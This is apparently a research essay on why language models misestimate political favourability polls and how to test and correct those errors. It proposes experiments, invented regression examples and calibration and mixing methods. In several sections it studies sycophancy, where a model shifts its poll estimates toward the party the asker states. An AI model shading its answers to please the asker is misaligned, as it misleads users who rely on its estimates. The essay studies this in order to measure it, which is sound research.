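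None of these changes separates all four explanations. For example, a model could overstate Democrats' favourability because its training text leaned left or because it treats an unidentified asker as a Democrat. Comparing politicians by party might not separate those two explanations, but changing the asker would. Several explanations may also be partly right, so a test should measure how many points of error each one contributes.

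### Does the estimate change with the asker?

Törnberg and Schimmel showed that models' own political answers depend on who is asking, but nobody has published the same test for models' estimates of public opinion. The 2024 election dataset already contains the answers needed for a first version of that test.

The documentation in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* lists favourability questions about Harris, Trump and Biden. The researchers asked the models every election question once on its own and 21 times with an added sentence, so each favourability question also has versions that begin with "I am a Democrat" and "I am a Republican".

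Parikh and colleagues left these versions out because they wanted the models' estimates without any information about the user. Cen and colleagues studied how stated identities changed the models' answers, but their analysis didn't include the exit-poll questions.

The test needs three figures from each model for each politician. Suppose that a model puts Harris at 60% when the prompt doesn't describe the asker. These are invented results for the other two versions:

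| Democratic asker | Republican asker | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 46% | The model adapts to the asker and treats an unnamed one much like a Democrat |
| 67% | 53% | The model adapts to the asker but treats an unnamed one as about neutral |
| 61% | 59% | The asker hardly matters, so the error has another cause |

The second result shows a 14-point gap between askers, but sycophancy wouldn't explain why the figure for an unnamed asker is 13 points above the exit poll, because that figure is exactly halfway between the other two. This reading assumes that the model adapts equally to both parties. The assumption is safer here than in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment because an estimate near 50% can move a long way in either direction.

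Some of the other added sentences would serve as controls. "I am White" and "I identify as a man" show how much an estimate changes when any personal statement comes before the question, although both also give a little information about how someone is likely to vote. If Harris's figure is higher after "I would like your opinion" than after "I would like a truthful response", the model may be mixing its own view of her into its estimate of the public's.

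One published result weakly suggests that sycophancy was not the main cause. Cen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most with the user's stated identity and GPT models' answers least. Yet GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo overstated Harris's favourability most, and Gemini with web search was among the closest to the polls. This evidence is weak because the comparison measured changes in wording on other questions, and GPT-4o did react strongly to the user's party.

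The dataset can't show which explanation is right, because it covers only three politicians and older models, whose answers often stayed the same for days. A model may also refuse more often when the user names a party, so a fair comparison would use only the days on which it gave a number for all three versions of the prompt.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, shows how to analyse such data. It compared pairs of answers to prompts that differed only in the user's stated nationality, with 256 pairs per comparison for each model. The model that judged which answer was more favourable to the aggressor didn't see the nationality. To test whether a shift could be due to chance, the researchers used a sign-flip test, which repeatedly reverses the direction of randomly chosen differences and counts how often the result is at least as large as the real one. They reversed all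 pairs from the same template together because those pairs are not independent.

Favourability estimates are numbers, so they don't need a judge, but all the answers about one politician should count as one group. If the asker had no effect, each politician's estimate would be as likely to move away from the asker's party as towards it. The estimates would all move towards it by chance one time in eight with three politicians, and about one time in a thousand with ten.

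### Is the error already in the base model?

Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-training usually made direct estimates more accurate, but they measured only the size of the errors, and their questions were about the economy. Researchers still need to measure both the size and direction of errors about politicians in the base and post-trained versions of the same model.

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it needs a text to continue, such as *In a national poll published this week, the share of adults with a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris was*. Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote separate prompts for the two kinds of model, and left out worked examples because the numbers in them might have influenced the estimates. But with separate prompts, a difference between the versions could come from the prompt instead of the training.

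Giving the post-trained model the same unfinished sentence as the base model separates the effect of post-training from the effect of the question's form. Suppose the base model completes the sentence with 54%, the post-trained model completes it with 55%, and the post-trained model answers a direct instruction with 62%. Post-training would then have changed the completion by only one point, and the instruction would have added seven. An explanation based on training text would have to account for the 54%, and one based on post-training or the form of the question would have to account for the other eight points.

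The 54% should be compared with polls from around the model's training cutoff. A base model could mispredict today's polls simply because opinion has changed since then.

An error that first appears after post-training could still come from skewed text. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's post-training data leaned further left than its main training text. Researchers could see when the error appears in models such as OLMo 2, whose developers published a version from each stage. The example answers are a likely cause if the error appears after training on them, while the ratings are more likely if it appears only after training on preferences. Researchers can't run this test on GPT-4o because OpenAI hasn't released its base model.

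### Does the error follow changes in opinion?

Harris's ratings rose after the models' cutoffs, so outdated knowledge should have made the models understate her favourability, but they overstated it. Verasight's simulation of the 2026 Senate races did err toward the older vote. Each result concerns a single change in opinion, and many other things could have affected it.

A better test would use one model and many politicians, some of whom had gained support since the model's cutoff and some of whom had lost it. If outdated knowledge were the only cause of the errors, the model would overstate support by six points for a politician who had lost six points and understate it by six for one who had gained six, regardless of party. Plotting the model's errors against the support each politician had lost would then give a line with a slope of 1. A slope of 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated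 to changes in opinion.

The main uncertainty is which period a model's estimates reflect, and Grief-Albert and colleagues say it isn't clear whether models reproduce the opinions of one era or a blend of several. A researcher could repeat the comparison using polls from the cutoff and from one and two years earlier, and see which set best predicts the estimates. This would work only if the politicians' ratings had changed in different ways over that time, because otherwise the three sets of polls would give similar results.

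Supplying a poll and varying its result would show how much a model still relies on its earlier estimate. In an invented example, a model answers 46% when the prompt includes a poll with the politician at 40%, and 54% when the same poll has the politician at 50%. The 10-point change in the poll moved the answer by 8 points, which implies a weight of 0.8 on the poll. If the model is averaging the poll with its earlier estimate M, that estimate has a weight of 0.2, and 0.8 × 40 + 0.2M = 46 gives M = 70%. Asking without any poll would test this. If the model answers 70%, it is probably averaging. If it answers 50%, the poll has affected the answer in some other way.

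### Does the error follow party or fame?

Separating party from fame requires dozens of politicians, not just Harris and Trump.

The simplest measure of a politician's fame is the share of people who have no opinion of them, which polls already report. But if a model produces too few "don't know" answers, as Morris's simulated respondents did, it will probably overstate both the favourable and unfavourable shares for little-known politicians. A researcher who looked only at the favourable share might mistake this for a bias in favour of newcomers.

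A person can also be famous but rarely polled. For models with open training data, such as OLMo 3, a researcher could count the reports of a politician's favourability in that data. This count would measure thin coverage more directly than name recognition does.

If only fame matters, a model's errors should be similar for little-known Democrats and little-known Republicans. If only party matters, its errors should be similar within each party but opposite in direction between them. If the model relies on a skewed picture of a politician's party when it lacks information about the politician, the gap between its errors for the two parties should be widest among the least-known politicians.

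### One experiment for all four questions

A single experiment could measure all these effects together. It might use 30 Democratic and 30 Republican politicians. Each group would include famous and little-known politicians, some whose ratings have risen and some whose ratings have fallen. Four open models with different training cutoffs would estimate each politician's favourability for three askers (a Democrat, a Republican and nobody in particular), with the answer options in two different orders. That makes 60 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 combinations, or 7,200 answers if each model answers five times. The researcher would also need polls of every politician from around each model's cutoff and from today.

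Tests need to present the answers in both orders because order can change a model's choice. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models choose between pairs of policy proposals on behalf of 3,268 real adults in Chile, France and Brazil. They repeated the choices with the proposals in reverse order, and with and without the person's position on a left-right scale. In the main comparisons, reversing the order changed 12% to 31% of the choices.

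Labelling the ends of the left-right scale for one model, Qwen3-32B, raised its agreement with the French participants by 12.1 points when the proposals were in their original order, but lowered it by 6.0 points when the order was reversed. The French data listed the participant's chosen proposal first, so a model that preferred the first option would have looked accurate in the original order. Testing only that order would have made the labels seem about four times as helpful as they were on average across both orders.

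For the favourability experiment, let P be the model's estimate, N the politician's favourability in today's polls, and C the favourability at the cutoff. A regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while allowing for the others, could then take this form:

P − N = α + βS + γAS + ηGS + δM + κO + φU + ψSU + e

The last term, e, is whatever the other terms don't explain. The values in the table's last column are invented.

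| Term | How to code it | What the coefficient measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | None | Error shared by all politicians | 1 |
| S | 1 for a Democrat, −1 for a Republican | β, the points added to Democrats and taken from Republicans | 4 |
| AS | A is 1 for a Democratic asker, −1 for a Republican, 0 for an unnamed one | γ, the points added when asker and politician share a party | 2 |
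| GS | G is 1 for an unnamed asker, otherwise 0 | η, the extra partisan lean when the prompt names no asker | 1 |
| M | C − N, the support lost since the cutoff | δ, the share of the change in opinion that the model missed | 0.5 |
| O | ½ with "favourable" first, −½ with it last | κ, the effect of moving "favourable" from last to first | 2 |
| U | Share with no opinion, minus the average, in tens of points | φ, the extra error for every 10 points more with no opinion | 1 |
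| SU | S multiplied by U | ψ, the extra partisan lean for every 10 points more with no opinion | 3 |

If η equals γ, the model treats an unnamed asker like a Democrat. If η is zero, it treats one as neutral.

Take a little-known Democrat who has gained 8 points since the cutoff, so M is −8. The share of people with no opinion is 20 points above average, so U is 2. With no named asker and "favourable" listed first, the expected error is

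1 + 4 + 0 + 1 − 4 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 11 points.

The error would be 12 points for a Democratic asker and 8 for a Republican one. For an unnamed asker it would be 11, or 9 if the answers were reversed. The model's outdated knowledge lowers its estimate by 4 points, so without it the 11-point error would be 15. Comparing the estimate only with today's polls would hide this effect.

If the politician is instead a Republican and everything else is the same, the terms that contain S change sign and the expected error becomes −11. The two politicians' errors average to zero, although the model is 11 points wrong about each.

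Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the same problem in research that uses simulated participants. Their example is a study of whether donations differ by political affiliation. If a model's predictions are slightly too high for one group and slightly too low for the other, the average can be right while the estimated difference between the groups is wrong. In a simple regression, the resulting bias in the coefficient is

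Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z),

where Z is the group and ε is the model's error. With two groups, this is just the difference between their average errors. A researcher who used the invented model to compare the two politicians' popularity would overstate the Democrat's advantage by 22 points.

Highly accurate labels can still produce biased estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression using them had a bias of about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues also criticise checking a model on one task and then trusting it on a similar one. The 2024 results for Trump and Harris show this risk, since a researcher who had checked the models only on Trump would have had little warning of the errors for Harris.

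Fitting the regression separately to the base and post-trained versions would show what post-training changed. If β were 3 in the base models and 4 after post-training, most of the lean would come from the pretraining text. If γ rose from near zero to 2, post-training would have made the models more sycophantic.

The number of politicians limits how precisely the experiment can measure partisan lean. If errors peculiar to each politician are typically 12 points, the margin of error on β would be about 17 points with one politician from each party and about 3 points with 30 from each. Asking the same questions about the same politicians thousands more times wouldn't reduce that margin. The effect of who is asking is easier to measure because the experiment compares answers about the same politician, so errors peculiar to that politician cancel out.

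As a final check, the researcher could fit the regression to some of the politicians and use it to predict the errors for the rest, as Gong and colleagues did with survey questions.

### What could spoil the results

A model with a later cutoff is usually newer, and may be larger and have had different post-training. If its estimates are closer to today's polls, the later cutoff may not be the reason. Giving each model its own α and β would remove differences between models in average error and partisan lean. The estimate of δ would then come from comparing politicians within each model, where the cutoff is the same for every politician.

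That comparison fails if opinion has moved along party lines. If nearly every Democratic politician has gained support since the cutoff and nearly every Republican has lost it, M would be negative for Democrats and positive for Republicans, and the regression could hardly separate outdated knowledge from a partisan lean. Each party's list therefore needs enough politicians whose ratings moved against their party's trend.

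Polling error can also make a model look outdated when it isn't. Today's poll, N, is used to calculate both the model's error, P − N, and the change in opinion, C − N. If that poll is three points too low, both figures will be three points too high, so they will seem related. Suppose real changes in opinion have a typical size of 6 points and each poll has a typical error of 3, all independent. Even if the true δ is zero, the regression will estimate it at about 9/(36 + 9 + 9), or 0.17. Using one pollster to measure the model's error and another to measure the change in opinion would remove this link, except for any error the pollsters share. Hullman and colleagues note that few studies of simulated participants consider noise in the human data.

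Fame and party will be linked in any list of political figures drawn from the news, because a president and vice president come from the same party, and so do many of the people journalists write about most. To separate the two, the researcher could match each Democrat with a Republican who holds a similar office and about whom a similar share of people have no opinion. Both lists should also include women and members of ethnic minorities. Otherwise, a model that tends not to predict low ratings for women might appear to favour Democrats.

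A model may also have memorized polls of well-known politicians. Those polls can still be used to explain its errors, since recalling an old poll is one way of relying on outdated information. But memorization makes the results a poor guide to politicians whom pollsters rarely ask about. Hullman and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues (2025), explain that a model's accuracy on one set of questions is a reliable guide to other questions only if none of the questions were in its training text. They recommend using models with documented training data, or questions that researchers can verify were written after the model's training cutoff. A review they cite found that only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on new material.

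Asking models what they remember is a quick but weak check. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models to report the published results of a 2022 national survey, but only if they recalled them. It asked about each question ten times, and the models always answered that they did not recall the results. The paper notes that the models could still have been trained on individual respondents' answers. A model's report about its own memory may also be wrong. For OLMo 3, searching the training text for each politician's polls would give better evidence.

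A researcher who only wants to know how accurate a model is for a fixed list of politicians, such as all current senators and governors, can instead test it on a random sample from the complete list. According to Hullman and colleagues, this gives a fair estimate of accuracy for the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the answers. The result would apply only to people on the list.

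Changing one detail of a prompt can change what the model assumes about the others, and this is the hardest problem to remove. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated it with 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they raised only the product's own price in the prompt, GPT-4o mini also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and for the price of a competing product. Among 991 real people, demand fell as the price rose, but the model's simulated demand rose at first and then fell.

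Adding "I am a Republican" to a favourability prompt could have a similar side effect, because a model might infer that the user meant a different poll, such as one by Fox News. If a model correctly predicted Trump's August 2024 result in the Fox poll for a Republican user and his result in AP-NORC's poll for a Democratic user, its answers would differ by six points even if neither was adjusted to please the user.

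Gui and Toubia call a way of prompting ambiguous if it uses the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. "What share of voters like Trump?" can be ambiguous because it doesn't specify the date or whether "voters" means registered voters, likely voters or people who have just voted. Stating the date, population, question wording and answer options would reduce the ambiguity.

A small clarification in the prompt can have a large effect on a model's predictions. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia first gave Qwen3-32B each person's political position as a bare number. They measured how closely the left-right divisions in the model's choices matched those among real Chileans. The correlation was −0.44 in the original order, so the model tended to divide the two sides the wrong way round. It rose to 0.41 after they labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right".

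But adding detail to a prompt can make predictions less accurate. When Gui and Toubia added the price of a competing product to a prompt about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought the drink only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers don't decide on that comparison alone. In another test, adding personal characteristics made the predictions more accurate at first and then less accurate. A favourability prompt should therefore include little beyond the details that define the poll.

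Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the researchers set the price at random. This reduced the average error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what customers would do. Some of the improvement may have come from that change, since other researchers have found that models often predict a group's answers better than they imitate its members.

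Telling the model that the asker's party was chosen at random could remove the sycophancy that the researcher wants to measure, because the model would have less reason to try to please the asker. The researcher could instead compare three prompts: a short one, one that fully describes the poll, and one that also explains that the party is random. If the gap between the predictions given to Democratic and Republican askers disappears with the second prompt, the model probably assumed that the two groups were asking about different polls. If it disappears only with the third, sycophancy is the more likely explanation.

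## Whether models share their errors and whether real polls can correct them

Someone who needs a favourability figure today can't wait for experiments like these, but could average several models, in the hope that their errors cancel out, or correct one model with real poll results. Bang and colleagues tried both methods with sixteen models, from small open ones to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Averaging barely helped, but correcting with real poll results helped a great deal.

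The researchers used 961 questions from seven older survey programmes, such as the General Social Survey and Afrobarometer, and 250 from new polls conducted in nine countries in October and November 2026, after every model's training. Thirteen models gave direct estimates without web search. For the three smallest, the researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer.

### A model's worth in respondents

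A model is worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as the answers of r people picked at random. If θ_k is the true share of people who choose answer k, a random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, added up over the answers, where

V = Σ θ_k(1 − θ_k).

Let G be the model's average squared error, added up in the same way. Setting G equal to V/r gives r = V/G.

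With the 2024 exit poll's figures for Harris (47% favourable, 52% unfavourable and 1% without an opinion), V is 0.249 + 0.250 + 0.010, or about 0.509. A model that predicted 60%, 35% and 5% would have squared errors of 0.0169, 0.0289 and 0.0016, so G is about 0.047 and the model is worth about 11 respondents. A prediction of 80%, 15% and 5% would be worth only two respondents, while an equal split among the answers would be worth three. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions before dividing.

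The sixteen models' predictions were worth 6 to 23 respondents on the older surveys and 7 to 49 on the new polls. Claude Fable 5.2 did best on both. Predicting an equal share for every answer was worth about 4 respondents on the older surveys and 5 on the new polls. The models probably did better on the new polls because most of those came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model was more accurate.

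Memorisation may have improved some of the older results. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the much-cited General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Its accuracy was also uneven, with a tenth of the older questions accounting for half of its total squared error, so a high average worth doesn't rule out a very large error about one politician.

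### Why averaging models barely helps

The average of two equally accurate models is worth 2/(1 + ρ) times as much as either model alone, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is twice as much if the errors are unrelated, but only 11% more if ρ is 0.8. Here ρ counts a constant bias as shared error, so two models that are both 10 points too high on every question have a ρ of 1.

On the older questions, averaging the answers of two models typically gained 2.7% over the better model, across all 120 pairs. Asking the same model twice and averaging its answers gained 1% to 3%. If all sixteen models had made unrelated errors, they would together have been worth 207 respondents. The best weighted average was worth 25, compared with 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone. On the new polls, the average was worth 50 and the best model 49. Even these small gains are overstated, because the researchers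 chose the weights using the same questions they used to score the averages.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) found a similar overlap when six models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six models.

When the best model in Bang and colleagues' test was off by more than five points on a share, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. The average squared distance between the two models' predictions was 0.011, compared with 0.028 and 0.031 between each model's predictions and the real results. A user who compared the models would often have seen two similar figures that were both wrong, so agreement between models is not evidence of accuracy.

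Disagreement between models is a more useful sign. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 points from the survey result. Given one invalid and one valid estimate, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 2024 results fit this pattern. The models' estimates varied much more for Harris than for Trump, which a researcher could have noticed without looking at any polls.

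### What shared errors say about the cause

Polling errors contribute some of the shared error because they affect every model's score in the same way, but their contribution is small. Chance error in a survey of 1,000 people adds less than 0.001 to the average squared error, and a house effect of three points on each of two answers adds about 0.002, both far below 0.028.

The models must therefore have something in common. Bang and colleagues suggest that without web search they all draw on largely the same public record and lack the same information. That would fit the view that skewed training text causes the errors. But companies may also post-train their models in similar ways, and every model that gave percentages received the same kind of request. The overlap in errors alone can't show which of these matters most.

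Missing recent polls can't be the only cause of the shared errors, because the models also shared errors on the older surveys, whose results were public before their training. The prompt's phrasing is also an unlikely explanation, since rewording it changed the errors very little. For four models, the errors under two wordings correlated at 0.82 to 0.94. A more general difficulty with estimating percentages could still affect all the models.

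Models don't always share their errors. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) used two open models to simulate voters choosing between the main candidates in South Korea's 2025 presidential election. Qwen3 gave the progressive candidate, Lee Jae-myung, 61.3% of the vote, and the mainly Korean-language model EXAONE gave him 41.6%. Lee won about 54.5% of the votes cast for the two main candidates, so the models' average of 51.5% was about 3 points too low, but closer than either model alone. Kang reports a gap of 2.1 points because the paper compares the average with Lee's 49.4% share in the full race, which included a third candidate. Models trained mainly on different languages may share fewer errors, but one race is too little evidence to conclude that.

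### Correcting a prediction with a known result

The same overlap that spoils averaging makes another method possible. Suppose a researcher wants one politician's favourability and already has a poll for another. The corrected estimate is

known result + (prediction for the target − prediction for the known politician).

If the model puts both politicians 10 points too high, the difference between its predictions is right and the correction removes the whole error. In general, the remaining error is e − e′, where e is the model's error for the target and e′ is its error for the known politician. If the two errors are typically the same size and have correlation ρ, the correction changes the average squared error from G to 2(1 − ρ)G, so it helps only if ρ is above 0.5. The average squared error falls by 60% if ρ is 0.8 and grows by 40% if ρ is 0.3.

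For a single pair of politicians, the correction helps only if the two errors are in the same direction and the known error is less than twice the target's. In this invented example, polls put Harris at 47% and the model predicts 60%, so its error is +13. The two other Democrats are hypothetical.

| Known politician | Poll | Model | Model's error | Corrected figure for Harris | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
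| Trump | 46% | 40% | −6 | 46 + (60 − 40) = 66% | +19 |
| Little-known Democrat | 41% | 51% | +10 | 41 + (60 − 51) = 50% | +3 |
| Long-established Democrat | 44% | 42% | −2 | 44 + (60 − 42) = 62% | +15 |

Correcting Harris's figure with Trump's makes it worse, because the model overstates hers and understates his. Correcting it with the figure of a Democrat whom the model overstates by a similar amount removes most of the error. The last row shows that sharing a party isn't enough. If errors depend on both party and how much text covers a politician, the researcher would need someone who resembles Harris in both.

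The choice of poll can matter as much as the choice of politician. Given the models' typical 2024 predictions for Trump, using Quinnipiac's poll of him to correct a 60% prediction for Harris would have raised it to between 65% and 68%. Using the ABC News/Ipsos poll instead would have lowered it to between 45% and 50%.

A cautious researcher can apply only part of the correction. If the two errors are typically the same size, subtracting a fraction λ of the known error makes the average squared error (1 + λ² − 2λρ)G, which is smallest when λ equals ρ. When ρ is 0.5, a full correction leaves the average squared error unchanged, but half the correction lowers it by 25%. The researcher would have to estimate ρ from other politicians with known ratings.

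*SYN-DIGITS* (2026) extends this idea by using simulated respondents to estimate how questions relate to one another, instead of assuming that they share an error. It then combines these relationships with real answers to some questions to predict the answers to another. On three datasets, this reduced the difference between predicted and real distributions by 46% to 57%. The method still relies on the model having learned the relationships correctly. If simulated voters were more consistently partisan than real ones, the correction would exaggerate the effect of party.

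### Supplying other results from the same survey

A researcher can also put the known results in the prompt. Bang and colleagues did this with 246 questions from The Economist/YouGov's weekly American poll, supplying the results of about half the questions in each edition. Predictions improved most when the supplied results included another question from the same battery, a set of similar questions such as favourability ratings of several public figures.

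For the 61 questions of this kind, Claude Fable 5.2's worth rose from 23 respondents to 125, and GPT-6 Astra's from 17 to 89. All thirteen models in this test improved, though Mistral Small, one of the weakest, rose only from 15 to 24. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a rise from 23 to 125 would cut the typical error from about 10 percentage points to 4.5. When the supplied results included no question from the same battery, the four models that gained most improved by 28% to 41%.

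These figures average over many kinds of question battery, so they don't show whether a Democrat's rating helps a model predict a Republican's. A model that sees ratings of politicians from both parties could in principle use the two sets differently, which simple subtraction can't do. Across all 246 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a poll of 54 respondents when the results were supplied in the prompt, and as accurate as a poll of 38 with the best of several arithmetic corrections.

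The supplied results and the target also came from the same respondents and the same pollster, so some of the improvement may reflect that pollster's house effect. That would help a researcher predict the pollster's results, but could mislead one who wants to know what the public thinks.

Real polls correct a model's estimates especially well when they ask the same question of a different population. For twenty American groups, such as women or young people, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a poll of 27 members of the group. Adding the model's predicted gap between the group and the whole country to the real national result raised that number to 116, and including the national result in the prompt raised it to 163. A good national poll of Harris's favourability could therefore help a model estimate her favourability among smaller groups, such as Hispanic voters, who are few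 in an ordinary sample.

Zerhoudi found the same pattern across countries. For each question, Zerhoudi measured the models' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for five others. This reduced the typical error from 19.4 points to 12.9, whereas subtracting the error from an unrelated question increased it to 24.6. Much of the error seems specific to the question, so the models' error about a politician in one population may be a better guide to their error about the same politician elsewhere than to their error about a different politician.

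Real ratings of other candidates help less in predicting individuals' answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models Taiwanese respondents' answers to 28 questions, including ratings of other candidates. The models then predicted each person's 0-to-10 rating of the presidential candidate Hou Yu-ih. They were exactly right 25% of the time, compared with 33% for a statistical method trained on other respondents. Exact matches are rare on an 11-point scale, and errors about individuals can cancel out in a national figure.

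### Calibration on past polls

After finding the 2024 errors, Parikh and colleagues proposed calibrating models on past polls, combining their predictions with current polls, and evaluating the models separately for each candidate, but they didn't test any of these remedies.

Calibration means measuring how far a model's past predictions were from real results and adjusting its new predictions by that amount. A past election can supply those results, but the adjustment helps only if the new error is similar to the old one. If a model overstated Democrats by 8 points last time and overstates them by 10 this time, subtracting 8 leaves an error of 2. If it now understates them by 4, subtracting 8 increases the error to 12. Calibration is therefore the remedy most vulnerable to a change in the direction of the bias.

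Calibration had uneven results in Kang's Korean experiment. Kang used four elections to learn how much weight to give each kind of simulated voter, applied those weights to a fifth, and repeated this until each of the five had been predicted. Compared with a plain average of four models, the calibrated predictions had smaller errors in 2020, 2022 and 2025, and almost the same error in 2017. In 2024, calibration raised the error from 1.3 points to 4.8 and changed the predicted winner from the right one to the wrong one. Averaged over the five elections, it reduced the error only from 6.1 points to 5.8.

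Even the successes may not come from learning about past bias. The biggest success was in 2020, when the error fell from 4.7 points to 2.4. When Kang shuffled the results of the other elections and refitted the weights, about half of the shuffled versions did just as well.

The errors of real polls have changed direction too. According to AAPOR, polls have rarely erred in the same direction for more than a couple of presidential elections in a row, and since the 1930s they have underestimated each party about equally often. In the last three presidential elections they overstated the Democrats' margin by an average of about 3.5 points, but in the 2026 House elections they understated it. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) puts the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the final polls and about 14 ahead in the vote. Subtracting the earlier 3.5 points from the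 Democrats' polled lead would have lowered it to about 5.5 points and increased the polling error from about 5 points to 8.5.

Morris thinks that most of the polling miss came from pollsters' assumptions about who would vote, and that most high-quality samples were politically representative. If so, favourability polls of all adults may have been more accurate than the voting polls, and a correction learned from election results would be wrong for the favourability polls.

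### Mixing predictions with current polls

Mixing is safer because it doesn't depend on the direction of past errors. Bang and colleagues treat the model as r extra respondents, so the combined estimate is

(n × poll result + r × prediction) / (n + r),

where n is the number of real respondents. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people puts Harris at 47% and a model worth 49 respondents predicts 60%. The combined figure is 47.6%. The model's error is still there, but the poll outweighs it by about 20 to one. With only 100 real respondents, the combined figure would be 51.3%.

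On average, the combination is worth n + r respondents. When Bang and colleagues set the weights using six survey programmes and tested them on the seventh, 20 real respondents were worth 43, and 100 were worth 123. The gain matters for a very small sample, but for a national poll of 1,000, 49 extra respondents would reduce the typical sampling error by only about 2%.

Mixing a model's estimates with polls can't remove an error that they share. In the 2026 Senate races, Verasight's simulated voters and the polling averages both leaned too far towards Republicans, so any mixture of them would also have done so on average. For the House, an equal mixture of Jonaitis and colleagues' simulation and the polling average would have put Democrats 13.7 points ahead, almost exactly the result Morris expects, but nobody could have known in advance that the two errors would cancel.

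Pollsters can also measure a model's error while they conduct a survey. Wei and Zhu (2026) tested a method called prediction-powered inference in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. The model predicts an answer for everyone in a very large file, such as census records, and for everyone who took the survey. The estimate is the average prediction for the file plus the average of each respondent's real answer minus the predicted one. If the model predicts that 60% of people in the census file and 61% of survey respondents view a politician favourably, but only 48% of respondents actually do, the estimate is 60 + (48 − 61) = 47%.

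The correction works whichever way the model errs, because it comes from current answers to the same question. Any bias in the survey remains. How much precision improves depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. If it explains 10% of the variation, the survey becomes as precise as one about 11% larger. On 83 opinion and health questions, statistical models trained on survey data gave gains of about 7% to 12%, and language models gave smaller ones.

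### Separate checks for each candidate

Checking a simulation against real answers to one question is little guide to its accuracy on another. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) compared four versions of a simulation that predicted the answers of 1,500 real Americans. The version that used GPT-5 and the most information about each person came within one point on voting intention for Congress, but was the least accurate of the four on Trump's approval.

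Checking each candidate separately avoids that mistake, but the result can go out of date quickly. If a model's prediction for Harris had stayed the same through the summer of 2024, correcting it with Gallup's June poll would still have produced the June figure in August, when it was 13 points too low.

Checking an estimate therefore requires a poll from about the same time, and that poll is usually a better guide than the estimate. On 44 questions that The Economist/YouGov repeated within five weeks, the previous result alone was as accurate as a poll of 286 respondents, while the best model without access to that result was as accurate as a poll of 86.
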